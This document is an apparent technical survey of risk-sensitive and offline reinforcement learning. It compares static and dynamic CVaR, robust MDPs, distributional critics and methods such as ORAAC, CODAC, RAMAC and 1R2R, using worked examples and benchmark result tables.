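Zhang, Hu and Li (2023) prove in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* that Bellman updates of this kind are contractions, so repeating them leads to the same solution from any starting point, as with ordinary Bellman updates.

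### Static and dynamic risk

Applying a risk measure $\rho$ at every step is different from applying it once to the whole return:

$$\text{static: } \rho\big(r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\big) \qquad \text{dynamic: } \rho\big(r_0 + \gamma\,\rho(r_1 + \gamma\,\rho(r_2 + \dots))\big).$$

For example, an agent might receive two independent, undiscounted rewards, each equal to 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. The total is 2 with probability 0.81, 1 with probability 0.18 and 0 with probability 0.01. The worst 10% of outcomes therefore consists of the 1% chance of a total of 0 and 9 percentage points of the 18% chance of a total of 1, so the static CVaR at level 0.1 is $0.09/0.1 = 0.9$.

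The nested calculation starts from the second step. The worst 10% of that step's outcomes are all 0, so its CVaR is 0. The first step's CVaR is then 0 for the same reason, and the total is 0.

The gap arises because the adversary can change path probabilities more under dynamic (nested) CVaR. Under static CVaR at level 0.1, it can multiply the probability of any complete path by at most 10. Under nested CVaR, it can apply a factor of 10 at every step, or 100 over two steps, which is enough to make the path with no reward certain. Over ten such steps, the static CVaR is about 7.15, while the nested CVaR is still 0. Matching the static value would require a nested level of about 0.18 for two steps and 0.35 for ten, so the nested level that corresponds to a given static level depends on the length of the episode.

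*On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) notes that static risk is often easier to interpret, but dynamic risk naturally has a Bellman equation. Dynamic risk is also time-consistent, meaning that the agent has no reason to abandon its plan partway through. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, notes that a policy that depends only on the current state can therefore be optimal for dynamic risk.

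### Why a static objective can need memory

An agent plays two rounds. The first pays 0 or 10 coins with equal probability. In the second, the agent chooses between a sure 5 coins and a gamble that pays 0 or 12 with equal probability. The agent maximises the static CVaR at level 0.5, the average total over the worst half of outcomes.

| Choice in the second round | Possible totals | Static CVaR at level 0.5 |
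|---|---|---|
| always the sure 5 | 5 or 15 | 5 |
| always the gamble | 0, 10, 12 or 22 | 5 |
| the gamble only after winning 0 | 0, 12 or 15 | 6 |
| the gamble only after winning 10 | 5, 10 or 22 | 5 |

The best plan depends on the first round's payout, although the second round offers the same options either way. A policy that ignores the payout gets 5, even if it chooses at random between the two options.

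This plan is not time-consistent. After a first round that pays 0, the gamble has a CVaR of 0 and the sure option has a CVaR of 5. An agent that reapplied its risk measure at this point would take the sure 5 and lose the plan's advantage.

The optimisation formula for CVaR shows that the agent needs to remember how much it has already won. For a fixed threshold $t$, maximising CVaR amounts to maximising the average of $\min(G, t)$, the return with everything above $t$ cut off. Here a suitable threshold is 12. After winning 0, the agent can still gain up to 12 coins that count, so it prefers the gamble, which is worth 6 on average, to the sure option, which is worth 5. After winning 10, only two more coins count. The sure option always delivers both, while the gamble delivers them half the time, so the agent takes the sure option.

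Bäuerle and Ott turned this idea into a general method in 2011 by adding a running total of past rewards to the state, so that ordinary dynamic programming works again for each threshold. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) proves that a search over a grid of starting values then comes close to the best static CVaR. According to *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026), a drawback of the original method is sparse feedback, because the agent learns how far it fell short of the threshold only when the episode ends.

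In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed tracking the adversary's remaining budget instead of past rewards. The method correctly splits a given policy's CVaR across steps, but it can fail when the algorithm also chooses the policy. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives an example in which the method computes a CVaR of 100 but selects an action whose true CVaR is 0. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) attributes the failure to a gap between the value the method computes for a policy and the policy's actual static CVaR.

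### The link to robust decision problems

A robust decision problem asks for the policy that does best when the environment is the worst in some set. Zhang and colleagues study a softer version, in which the adversary can choose any transition probabilities $\hat P_t$ at each step but pays a penalty $D$ for departing from the nominal ones, $P$:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\hat P_0, \hat P_1, \dots} \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat P}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \big(\, r(s_t,a_t) + \gamma\, D(\hat P_t, P)\,\big)\Big].$$

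The soft robust problem becomes the standard robust problem if $D$ is zero up to some distance from $P$ and infinite beyond it. Zhang and colleagues prove that the soft robust problem has the same values as a risk-sensitive problem if $D$ is the penalty in the dual form of the risk measure. Some optimal policy then always takes the same action in a given state, and the worst transition probabilities do not change over time.

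For the entropic measure, $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence divided by the risk parameter. The divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. Suppose the next state is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, and the risk parameter is 0.2. The adversary raises the probability of the bad state to about 0.45, which lowers the expected value to 5.49. Adding the penalty of 2.04 gives a total of 7.53.

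The equivalence requires a convex risk measure that is applied to the next state's value at every step, so it concerns a form of dynamic risk. It also requires that the adversary be free to choose separately for each state and action. For example, if two slot machines have the same maker and are either both generous or both stingy, this adversary can still make one generous and the other stingy. Zhang and colleagues measure risk separately for each action and then average over the policy's random choices. Their values therefore match the usual definition of dynamic risk for deterministic policies but can differ for randomised ones.

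A risk-averse agent can still be misled by an incorrect model, because CVaR and the entropic measure only rescale the model's probabilities and so leave an outcome with probability zero at zero. If the dataset contains a single pull of a slot machine, which paid 10 coins, a model fitted to that record gives 10 coins a probability of 1, and the CVaR is 10 at every level. If a machine instead has a million records and pays either 0 or 10, both measures still shift probability towards the payout of 0, even though hardly anything about the machine remains unknown.

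The same equation can represent uncertainty about the environment if the adversary instead chooses from all the transition probabilities that are plausible given the data. Rigter describes the usual robust approach as averse to uncertainty about the environment and neutral towards randomness within it.

### Distributional critics

Many risk-averse methods leave the Bellman update for expected values behind and learn the whole distribution of returns. With $Z(s,a)$ for the random return from a state and action, the distributional Bellman update is

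$$Z(s,a) \;\overset{D}{=}\; r + \gamma\, Z(s',a'),$$

where the symbol means that both sides have the same distribution. In the two-step example, the last step returns 0 with probability 0.1 and 1 with probability 0.9. Adding the first step's random reward gives 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.01, 0.18 and 0.81. The static CVaR of 0.9 can be read directly from this distribution.

The critic usually learns the quantiles of $Z$ by quantile regression. Let $\delta$ be the target minus the predicted quantile at level $\tau$. The loss is

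$$\ell_\tau(\delta) = \begin{cases} \tau\,|\delta| & \text{if the prediction is too low,} \\ (1-\tau)\,|\delta| & \text{if it is too high.} \end{cases}$$

At $\tau = 0.1$, a prediction that is too high is penalised nine times as heavily per unit as one that is too low. The average loss is smallest when 10% of targets lie below the prediction, which makes the prediction the 10% quantile. In practice, researchers smooth the loss near zero to stabilise training. CVaR at level $\alpha$ is the average of the quantiles between 0 and $\alpha$. With 32 quantiles, CVaR at level 0.1 depends on only about three of them.

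The learned spread reflects random rewards, random transitions and the policy's random choices. Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani (2021) point out in *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that it does not include the randomness of the dataset, so it does not measure how well the data support the estimate.

### Why choosing by CVaR at each step goes wrong

The simplest way to make a distributional critic risk-averse is to choose, in every state, the action whose return has the highest CVaR. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) describes this rule and reports that Lim and Malik found cases in 2022 where the rule achieves neither the best static nor the best dynamic CVaR.

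Extending the two-round game gives a counterexample. Before the first round, the agent can instead flip two coins, each paying 0 or 11.

| Plan | Static CVaR at level 0.5 | Nested CVaR at level 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| game, always the sure 5 | 5 | 5 |
| game, the gamble only after winning 0 | 6 | 0 |
| two coins | 5.5 | 0 |

In the second round of the game, the sure option has a CVaR of 5 and the gamble has a CVaR of 0, so the rule takes the sure 5. The game is therefore worth 5 at the start. The two coins have a static CVaR of 5.5, so the rule chooses them. But the best static and dynamic plans both involved playing the game. The static plan was to gamble after a bad first round, and the dynamic plan was to take the sure 5.

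The rule fails because it mixes the two definitions. It evaluates each choice by the static CVaR from that point on, but as if later choices will follow a different static objective. Keeping track of past rewards doesn't help by itself, because the rule would still evaluate only future rewards.

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested the rule in an online task. The rule produced a noisy policy with worse returns than a method that adjusts the policy directly to raise its CVaR. A corrected distributional method matched the direct method.

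### ORAAC and CODAC

The first offline risk-averse methods used this step-by-step rule and added a separate mechanism for missing data. Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause (2021), in *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced ORAAC, the offline risk-averse actor-critic. As in BCQ, a generative network that imitates the behaviour policy proposes an action $b$, and a second network adjusts it:

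$$\pi(s) = b + \lambda\, \xi(s,b).$$

The adjustment network raises the CVaR that the distributional critic predicts, and $\lambda$ limits how far it can move the action. Armengol Urpí and colleagues justify using a policy without memory with a theorem that, for many risk measures, at least one such policy is optimal. That argument suits dynamic risk, but their stated objective is a risk measure of the whole return.

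The ORAAC experiments add random penalties to the D4RL robot tasks because the tasks are otherwise deterministic. HalfCheetah loses 70 points with probability 0.1 at each step above a speed limit, to represent the robot breaking. Hopper and Walker2d lose 50 and 30 points respectively, with the same probability, when they lean too far. ORAAC was trained with CVaR at level 0.1. The table compares it on the medium datasets with two variants, one that maximises expected return and one without the imitation network. Each cell gives the mean return, then the average of the worst 10% of returns.

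| Dataset | ORAAC | Without risk aversion | Without imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 331 / 214 | 341 / 66 | −52 / −55 |
| Walker2d | 1,282 / 751 | 308 / 31 | 92 / 55 |
| Hopper | 1,482 / 1,416 | 1,098 / 1,008 | 113 / 71 |

Without the imitation network, risk aversion did not protect the agent from missing data. The same version had worked well on a simulated car that the agent could drive during training. It kept the car below the speed limit and averaged 48 points, both overall and in its worst episodes. A risk-neutral agent averaged 79.8 overall but only 15.6 in its worst 10% of episodes. The car and robot tests used the same objective, so missing data probably caused the collapse on the robot data.

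CODAC, the conservative offline distributional actor-critic of Ma and colleagues, lowers quantiles instead of imitating behaviour. Its penalty extends that of CQL from the mean to the whole distribution. After each update, every quantile of an action's return falls by the same amount $c(s,a)$:

$$F^{-1}_{\text{new}}(\tau) = F^{-1}_{\text{target}}(\tau) - c(s,a).$$

With the squared-error form of the loss, $c$ is half the penalty weight times

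$$\frac{\mu(a \mid s) - \pi_\beta(a \mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a \mid s)},$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of actions to be penalised, in practice close to the current policy. If the policy takes an action half the time and the data show it 10% of the time, the ratio is 4. For an action with these shares reversed it is −0.8, which raises the quantiles. The ratio depends on proportions and not on counts, so ten times as many records with the same proportions would leave it unchanged.

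Ma and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a large enough penalty makes every learned quantile a lower bound on the true one. The bound therefore also holds for the mean, CVaR and any other weighted average of quantiles. The theorem assumes that every action appears at least once in every recorded state, which is impossible when actions are continuous.

Each update shifts the whole distribution down by a constant, so it lowers the mean and the CVaR equally. CODAC therefore has separate settings for missing data (the penalty weight) and chance (the CVaR level).

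The main test was a navigation task in which crossing a red zone carries a small chance of a large penalty. The data came from a risk-neutral agent that often crossed the zone. The table gives results for a simple point-shaped robot over 100 test episodes.

| Method | Mean return | Average of worst 10% | Steps in the red zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODAC, CVaR at level 0.1 | −6.1 | −14.7 | 0 |
| CODAC, expected return | −8.6 | −52.0 | 108 |
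| ORAAC | −10.7 | −64.1 | 139 |
| CQL | −7.5 | −43.4 | 93 |

On a four-legged robot, optimising CVaR reduced the steps in the red zone from 936 to 348 and raised the worst 10% of returns from −847 to −687, but slightly lowered the mean return. ORAAC did worse on both robots, which Ma and colleagues attribute to it imitating a dataset full of poor and risk-neutral behaviour.

The CVaR objective had a less clear benefit on the D4RL robots with random penalties, improving the worst 10% of returns on only about half of the datasets. On the medium Walker2d data, it lowered the average of those returns from 1,159 to 902, and Ma and colleagues suggest that noisy CVaR estimates made training unstable. The penalty for missing data mattered much more. Removing it from the risk-neutral version reduced normalised scores on three medium-expert datasets from 94–112 to 6–26. Ma and colleagues chose the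 penalty weight by running policies in the environment, which a purely offline user could not do.

Penalising every quantile of the return distribution has no clear advantage over penalising the mean when only the mean matters. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) trained an offline method to schedule jobs and replaced its penalty on the mean with CODAC's penalty on all quantiles. Even the best setting of the CODAC penalty gave slightly worse schedules on average.

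### Static spectral measures on fixed datasets

In *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, Moghimi and Ku optimise the risk of the whole episode from a fixed dataset. They extend the state with the discounted reward so far, $g$, and the current discount factor, $c = \gamma^t$. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Use the critic's return distribution at the start of the episode to build a concave function $h$ that represents the risk measure.
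2. Train the policy to maximise $\mathbb{E}[h(g + cZ)]/c$, the average of $h$ over the return of the whole episode, rescaled to the current step.

For CVaR, $h$ cuts off returns above the current $\alpha$-quantile of the episode's return, which corresponds to the threshold of 12 in the game. An earlier value-based method, *Beyond CVaR* (2025), also targets static spectral measures.

Moghimi and Ku prove that, in small problems, each round of training improves the policy or leaves it unchanged, but this does not guarantee the best policy. In the two-round game, suppose training starts from a policy that always takes the sure 5. Its total is 5 or 15, so the 50% quantile is 5. With returns capped at 5, the gamble after a bad first round is worth 2.5 and the sure option is worth 5. The policy therefore stays the same, and its CVaR remains at 5 instead of 6. Searching over many thresholds, as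 in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, would avoid this problem.

A separate term again protects against missing data. The more successful version builds on TD3BC, an offline algorithm that penalises departures from the recorded actions. The table compares TD3BC with the version that optimises a weighted average of the mean and CVaR. Each cell gives the mean score, then the score for the worst 10% of outcomes for HIV treatment and the worst 20% elsewhere.

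| Task | TD3BC | With the static risk measure |
|---|---|---|
| simulated HIV treatment | 71.8 / 37.3 | 76.0 / 43.7 |
| investment portfolio, held-out years | 100.0 / 0.8 | 84.5 / 30.7 |
| HalfCheetah with random penalties | 52.8 / 43.2 | 52.8 / 38.6 |
| Hopper with random penalties | 68.3 / 56.6 | 54.2 / 43.4 |
| Walker2d with random penalties | 86.3 / 69.8 | 88.7 / 81.9 |

In the HIV simulator, the agent sets the doses of two drugs 50 times over 1,000 days, and the drugs' effectiveness varies at random. The portfolio task uses daily prices for a US share fund, a gold fund and cash from 2005 to 2024, with the last fifth of the period held out for testing. On the portfolio task, using the risk measure lowered the average return somewhat but made returns in bad quarters much better, though the worst-case score varied by about 16 points between training runs.

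Optimising to improve bad outcomes made them worse on two of the three robots. Moghimi and Ku suggest that the low quantiles were too noisy because few samples determine them.

The static-risk method beat ORAAC and CODAC by a wide margin on HIV treatment, where they scored 1.9 and 10.9 in the worst 10%. But TD3BC scored 37.3 without any risk measure, so most of the lead comes from the underlying algorithm. One experiment isolates the effect of static risk by keeping the algorithm fixed and switching to step-by-step risk. The step-by-step version was more conservative and had lower average returns. However, that comparison was online, in a simulated trading task, so it does not show how much the static objective contributes to the offline results.

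### Generative policies

ORAAC's adjustment can push an action out of the data even when the imitated action was well supported. Suppose drivers in the dataset pass an obstacle on the left or on the right. A small adjustment to an action at the edge of either group can produce one that no driver took. Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani (2026), in *RAMAC*, instead train the whole policy on one loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{imitation loss} - \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z(s,a))\big].$$

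The main version uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an action through a series of small corrections. It can represent several separate groups of actions. The CVaR term shifts probability from one group to another, and the imitation term discourages actions that fall between groups.

To explain why imitation helps, Fukazawa and colleagues bound the share of actions outside the behaviour policy's range by $1 - e^{-K}$, where $K$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the behaviour policy to the learned one. At $K = 0.01$, this is about 1%. A second bound limits how much CVaR can differ between the two policies, but it is loose. If scores range from 0 to 100, it allows CVaR at level 0.1 to differ by 71 points at the same $K$. The diffusion model trains on a substitute for the divergence, so neither bound applies to it exactly.

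The experiments use D4RL robots with random penalties, five training runs and 50 test episodes. Each cell gives the mean return, then the average return of the worst 10% of episodes, which is five episodes. FQL is a risk-neutral method with a related type of generative policy.

| Dataset | RAMAC | FQL | ORAAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 917 / 805 | 844 / 754 | 796 / 743 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 1,709 / 573 | 1,309 / 468 | 970 / 359 |
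| Hopper medium-expert | 1,278 / 801 | 341 / −9 | 714 / 375 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 526 / 279 | 434 / 225 | 19 / −34 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 616 / 145 | 411 / 5 | 127 / −204 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 386 / −8 | 373 / −62 | −18 / −129 |

RAMAC had the best mean and tail performance on all six datasets. Fukazawa and colleagues also counted actions that were unusually far from recorded actions in similar states. On the medium-expert data, these made up about 1% of RAMAC's actions and between 6% and 29% of ORAAC's. Giving ORAAC a diffusion model for its imitation step raised its share of such actions to between 19% and 35%, which supports the claim that the adjustment causes the problem.

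The comparison provides less evidence about risk aversion. RAMAC improved the mean as well as the tail, which could reflect a better policy. Its objective also still applies CVaR separately in each state. Some baselines performed far below their original results. CODAC's mean on the Hopper medium-replay data was −48, while Ma and colleagues reported 1,551 on a dataset of the same kind. The set-ups are not identical, but a gap that large suggests tuning affected the ranking.

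### Pessimism set quantile by quantile

CODAC lowers all quantiles equally, but limited data do not make them equally uncertain. Iwaki and Osogami (2026), in *Distorted Distributional Policy Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, derive how the error depends on the quantile. With $N$ records, the standard error of the $\tau$-quantile after one update is at most about

$$\frac{1}{f(z_\tau)}\sqrt{\frac{\tau(1-\tau)}{N}},$$

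where $f(z_\tau)$ is the density of returns at that quantile. In the tails the density is low, so the error is large. For 100 direct observations of a standard normal return, the standard error is 0.13 for the median, 0.17 for the 10% quantile and 0.37 for the 1% quantile.

Their method, distorted distributional evaluation, trains ten distributional critics and measures their disagreement separately for each quantile. The target for quantile $j$ is

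$$r + \gamma\,\hat\mu_j(s',a') - \beta\,\hat\sigma_j(s,a),$$

where $\hat\mu_j$ and $\hat\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of that quantile across the critics. Where the critics disagree most about the low quantiles, CVaR falls by more than the mean, so an action with little data also looks riskier. In CODAC, the corresponding shift leaves the shape of the distribution alone.

The formula has a weakness offline because it penalises disagreement about the recorded action $a$ but not about the next action $a'$. If $a'$ is absent from the data and the critics overestimate its value, the error goes directly into the target. By contrast, PBRL penalises disagreement about $a'$ and also trains directly on actions outside the data. The formula's critics also share a target, which Ghasemipour and colleagues showed can turn a penalty into a bonus.

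Iwaki and Osogami tested the method on one simulated inventory problem, using data that mixed an expert's decisions with random ones. Over ten training runs, the method learned more stably than CODAC and finished with a better mean and a better worst 10%, though they report these results only as a graph. Both methods used their best settings from a small search, but the new one had an ensemble of ten critics. To show that the gain comes from treating the quantiles differently, they would need to test a version with the same ensemble and an equal penalty on every quantile.

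## One risk measure applied to both kinds of uncertainty

ORAAC, CODAC and their successors use a risk measure to handle random outcomes and a separate mechanism to handle missing data. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2023) presents 1R2R, a model-based algorithm that uses risk aversion alone to steer the policy away from both random outcomes and actions that the data do not cover.

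### Averaging the possible environments

The method starts from the posterior over environments and averages it into a single transition function:

$$\bar T(s' \mid s,a) = \int T(s' \mid s,a)\, P(T \mid \mathcal{D})\, dT.$$

With $\bar M$ for the environment that has these transitions, the objective is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi\; \rho_\infty^\pi(\bar M),$$

where $\rho_\infty$ is dynamic risk: a coherent risk measure $\rho$, applied at every step through the risk-sensitive Bellman equation.

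Averaging the candidate environments converts epistemic uncertainty into ordinary randomness. Luis and colleagues note that the averaged transitions stay random even if every candidate is deterministic. In the averaged environment, the untried slot machine pays 10 coins half the time, like the erratic machine. CVaR at level 0.8 is 3.75 coins for both, so the agent prefers a third machine that always pays 4.

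A risk measure applied to one fitted model ignores any outcome that has zero probability in that model. If the measure is instead applied to the average over plausible environments, it takes into account every outcome that is possible in at least one of them.

### Why the two variances add up

Rigter and colleagues work out the penalty exactly for a simple case in which the state is a single number. Model $i$ predicts a normal distribution for the next state, with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_A$, the aleatoric part. The means themselves differ between models, following a normal distribution with mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_E$, the epistemic part. Drawing a model at random and then a next state from that model gives

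$$s' = \mu_0 + \sigma_E\,\varepsilon_1 + \sigma_A\,\varepsilon_2,$$

where $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are independent standard normal variables. The variance of $s'$ is therefore $\sigma_E^2 + \sigma_A^2$.

Suppose that near $\mu_0$ the value of the next state changes linearly, with slope $K$. The value is then also normal, with standard deviation $|K|\sqrt{\sigma_E^2+\sigma_A^2}$. The CVaR of a normal variable lies a fixed number of standard deviations below its mean, so

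$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = V(\mu_0) - c_\alpha\,|K|\sqrt{\sigma_E^2 + \sigma_A^2}, \qquad c_\alpha = \frac{\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\big)}{\alpha}.$$

At level 0.2, $c_\alpha$ is 1.40. With $K = 1$, $\sigma_A = 3$ and $\sigma_E = 4$, the combined standard deviation is 5 and the penalty is 7.0. Because of the factor $K$, uncertainty about the next state adds no penalty if it makes no difference to the value, as in MOBILE.

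Because of the square root, the extra penalty for missing data is smallest where the environment is noisiest. An epistemic standard deviation of 1 adds 1.40 to the penalty in a deterministic environment, but only 0.23 where $\sigma_A$ is already 3.

### One step with ten candidates

To approximate the posterior, 1R2R trains seven neural networks on the dataset, keeps the five that predict held-out transitions best and gives each equal weight. Training then repeats the following loop:

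1. Start from a recorded state and let the current policy choose an action.
2. Draw ten candidate next states from the ensemble.
3. Estimate the value of each candidate with the current critic.
4. Reweight the ten candidates towards low values, as the risk measure prescribes, and draw one of them.
5. Add the transition to the simulated data and continue from the new state, for one or five steps in all.
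6. Update the policy and critic with soft actor-critic, on batches that are half real and half simulated.

The critic estimates only an average, as in risk-neutral methods. Low-value next states appear more often in the simulated data, so that average becomes the risk-averse value.

Suppose the critic assigns the ten candidates values of 1, 5, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 15 and 16. Each starts with probability 0.1. CVaR at level 0.2 lets the adversary multiply a probability by at most $1/0.2 = 5$, so the two worst candidates get probability 0.5 each and the other eight get 0.

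| Candidate's value | Original probability | CVaR at level 0.2 | CVaR at level 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.111 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.111 |
| 8 to 15 (seven candidates) | 0.1 each | 0 | 0.111 each |
| 16 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| average value | 10 | 3 | 9.33 |

With a reward of 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the critic's average target falls from 10.9 to 3.97 at level 0.2. The candidate worth 1 might come from a model that disagrees with the other four, and the candidate worth 5 from an unlucky draw on which all five models agree, but the algorithm does not distinguish between these cases.

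In their experiments, Rigter and colleagues used much milder levels, between 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.9, which they selected for 9 of the 12 D4RL datasets, the reweighting discards only the best of the ten candidates. The effect accumulates because the critic's later estimates already contain the same reduction.

They also tried the Wang risk measure, which shifts probability smoothly from the best candidates to the worst instead of discarding some candidates. It did worse on the noisiest tests, so they recommend CVaR. The scores below are for CVaR.

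### Results on deterministic robots

The D4RL locomotion tasks contain almost no randomness, so they test whether risk aversion can deal with missing data. Over the 12 datasets, 1R2R averaged 67.8, compared with 61.3 for CODAC and 24.5 for ORAAC. The best risk-neutral methods scored slightly higher. RAMBO, an earlier method by the 1R2R team that trains the environment model to be pessimistic, averaged 68.9, and the model-free method ATAC averaged 68.4.

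Although 1R2R and ATAC have similar averages overall, 1R2R averaged higher on the random datasets (25.1 against 9.4), and ATAC averaged higher on the medium-expert datasets (107.0 against 89.5).

Two ablations, each removing one part of the algorithm, help show what produces these scores. The first removes the reweighting, which leaves ordinary model-based learning. Its value estimates diverged on three datasets: random Hopper, random Walker2d and medium-expert Walker2d. On the other nine, it averaged 72.8 and 1R2R averaged 76.0. Removing the reweighting lowered the score on medium-replay Hopper from 92.9 to 55.3 but raised it on medium Walker2d from 63.9 to 85.3. Most of the benefit of risk aversion on D4RL thus came from preventing the three divergences.

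The second ablation keeps the reweighting but uses a single model, so the candidates differ only by that model's predicted noise. Training diverged on two of the three random datasets, and the medium-expert average fell from 89.5 to 59.0. The method's performance on these datasets evidently depended largely on disagreement between models, as one would expect in a deterministic environment.

### Currency exchange and HIV treatment

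The next two tests involve real randomness. In the currency task, the agent must convert 100 units of one currency into another before a deadline. The exchange rate starts near 1 and drifts randomly towards 1.5, so waiting earns more on average but sometimes ends in a forced sale at a bad rate. The data come from a policy that converts nothing on 80% of steps and a random share on the rest.

The HIV task uses the drug-dosing simulator and adds noise to each drug's effectiveness, with a standard deviation of 15% of the drug's usual strength. The data record an agent's training until it reached about 40% of expert performance.

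Rigter and colleagues scored both tasks by static CVaR at level 0.1, which is the average score over the worst 10% of episodes. Each cell gives the mean score over all episodes, then the CVaR.

| Method | Currency exchange | HIV treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1R2R | 78.8 / 64.0 | 73.5 / 53.9 |
| 1R2R without risk aversion | 99.7 / 31.4 | 56.7 / 41.2 |
| 1R2R without the ensemble | 80.1 / 61.3 | 64.3 / 47.3 |
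| CODAC | 74.0 / 67.6 | 59.9 / 26.7 |
| RAMBO | 99.6 / 28.7 | 73.3 / 52.5 |
| TD3BC | 100.4 / 27.0 | 70.5 / 35.8 |

The currency task gives the clearest evidence that 1R2R avoids aleatoric uncertainty. Risk aversion doubled the score in bad episodes and lowered the average return by about 21 points. Removing the ensemble lowered the score in bad episodes by only 2.7 points, which is within the variation between training runs. The agent's trades do not affect the exchange rate, so even data from a random policy shows how the rate moves, which leaves little epistemic uncertainty for the ensemble to detect. CODAC scored even higher than 1R2R in the worst episodes, but its average return was slightly lower.

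Rigter's thesis includes an earlier version of this experiment, which compares CVaR levels of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Each lower level gave fewer bad outcomes and a lower average, so the CVaR level controls the degree of caution.

The HIV results are harder to interpret. Without risk aversion, training became unstable in some runs, and the mean score fell along with the score for the worst 10% of episodes. The gain from 41.2 to 53.9 may therefore reflect fewer failed runs rather than safer treatment choices. RAMBO, which has no objective for avoiding risk from chance, came within 1.4 points of 1R2R in the worst episodes.

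The low scores of the other risk-averse methods (ORAAC scored 0.5) may have a different cause. Rigter and colleagues suggest that a distributional critic has trouble learning the tail of the returns from a fixed and very noisy dataset. 1R2R avoids this problem because it doesn't need a distributional critic.

### Robots pushed at random

For the last test, Rigter and colleagues added a horizontal wind force to Hopper and Walker2d. The force changes a little at each step and can knock the robot over. Each robot has datasets for two wind strengths, in three grades. For each grade, the table shows the score for the worst 10% of episodes, averaged over the four datasets.

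| Grade | 1R2R | CODAC | RAMBO | CQL | TD3BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium | 31.2 | 32.4 | 25.5 | 36.8 | 35.5 |
| medium-replay | 42.9 | 34.4 | 36.2 | 31.5 | 29.6 |
| medium-expert | 36.6 | 36.5 | 25.6 | 58.9 | 58.5 |

Rigter and colleagues report that 1R2R did best on the medium and medium-replay data. Its combined average on the two grades was 37.0, compared with 34.2 for CQL, but the lead comes entirely from medium-replay. Over all 12 datasets, CQL and TD3BC performed better than 1R2R in their worst episodes, although neither accounts for risk.

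1R2R's weakest results were again on medium-expert data. On Walker2d in strong wind, it scored 10.8 and TD3BC scored 60.2. Rigter and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that model-based methods struggle with datasets that mix different kinds of behaviour. TD3BC stays close to the recorded actions, which works well when half of them come from an expert.

Removing risk aversion made training diverge on three of the 12 datasets. On the other nine, adding it raised the average for the worst episodes from 30.2 to 42.0, and raised the mean even more, from 55.9 to 75.1. An agent that gave up some average return for safety would show the opposite pattern, so the reweighting probably helped mainly by stopping the policy from exploiting model errors. A test without the ensemble would have helped to settle the question, but none was run on these tasks.

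Rigter's thesis acknowledges that average and worst-case scores are strongly correlated on these robots, perhaps because the same policy is best for both. The currency task does have a distinct trade-off between the two, but the thesis describes it as a toy problem.

### Real data without the reweighting

Half of each training batch consists of recorded transitions, which 1R2R does not reweight, so the critic learns the ordinary average for these. If the ten candidates above stood for an action with plenty of records, equal numbers of real and simulated targets would pull the estimate to about 6.5, halfway between the mean of 10 and the CVaR of 3. An untried action has only simulated targets. In practice, the algorithm therefore applies the full risk penalty to uncertainty from missing data and roughly half of it to randomness in well-recorded actions, although the objective does not distinguish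 between the two.

On six Walker2d datasets with wind, training on simulated data alone cut the average for the worst episodes from 28.5 to 7.2, and the mean from 64.5 to 27.3. Rigter and colleagues say that risk aversion alone keeps the policy near the data, but on these tasks it was not enough to produce a good policy.

Approximating the stated objective more closely did not help either. With 15 models instead of 5, the average for the worst episodes was 23.6, and with 50 candidates instead of 10, it was 26.3.

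One likely reason is that each model predicts a normal distribution, which cannot represent an action that leads to one of two separate outcomes. A model trained on next states of 0 and 10 predicts a spread around 5, and most of its candidate next states never occur. For the same reason, the method does not suit the ORAAC tasks, where a robot receives either a large penalty or none. Recorded transitions correct some of these errors because they show where the robot went.

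### Lasting errors treated as fresh noise

Rigter and colleagues train 1R2R to optimise dynamic risk but evaluate it on static risk. They argue that applying risk aversion at every step discourages the policy from leaving the region the data covers at any point in the episode. They add that optimising static risk would require reweighting whole simulated episodes, which accumulate model errors. However, dynamic risk makes it hard to say what the trained policy optimises over an episode. Moghimi and Ku also object that using a fixed risk level at every step can make a policy too conservative, and Rigter and colleagues acknowledge this.

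The averaged environment causes a separate problem. At each step, 1R2R draws candidate next states from all five models, regardless of which model supplied the previous state. But a model that is wrong about the wind or a drug is wrong for the whole episode. Redrawing treats that lasting error as new noise at every step.

This need not affect the average return. Luis and colleagues show that, under the assumptions behind their equation for epistemic variance, the average value over possible environments equals the value in the averaged environment. But the effect on risk is large. Over 100 pulls, both slot machines average 500 coins, but the standard deviation of the total is 50 for the erratic machine and 500 for the untried one. Static CVaR at level 0.1 would be about 412 coins for the erratic machine and 0 for the untried one. These differences disappear in the averaged environment, where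 the two games are identical.

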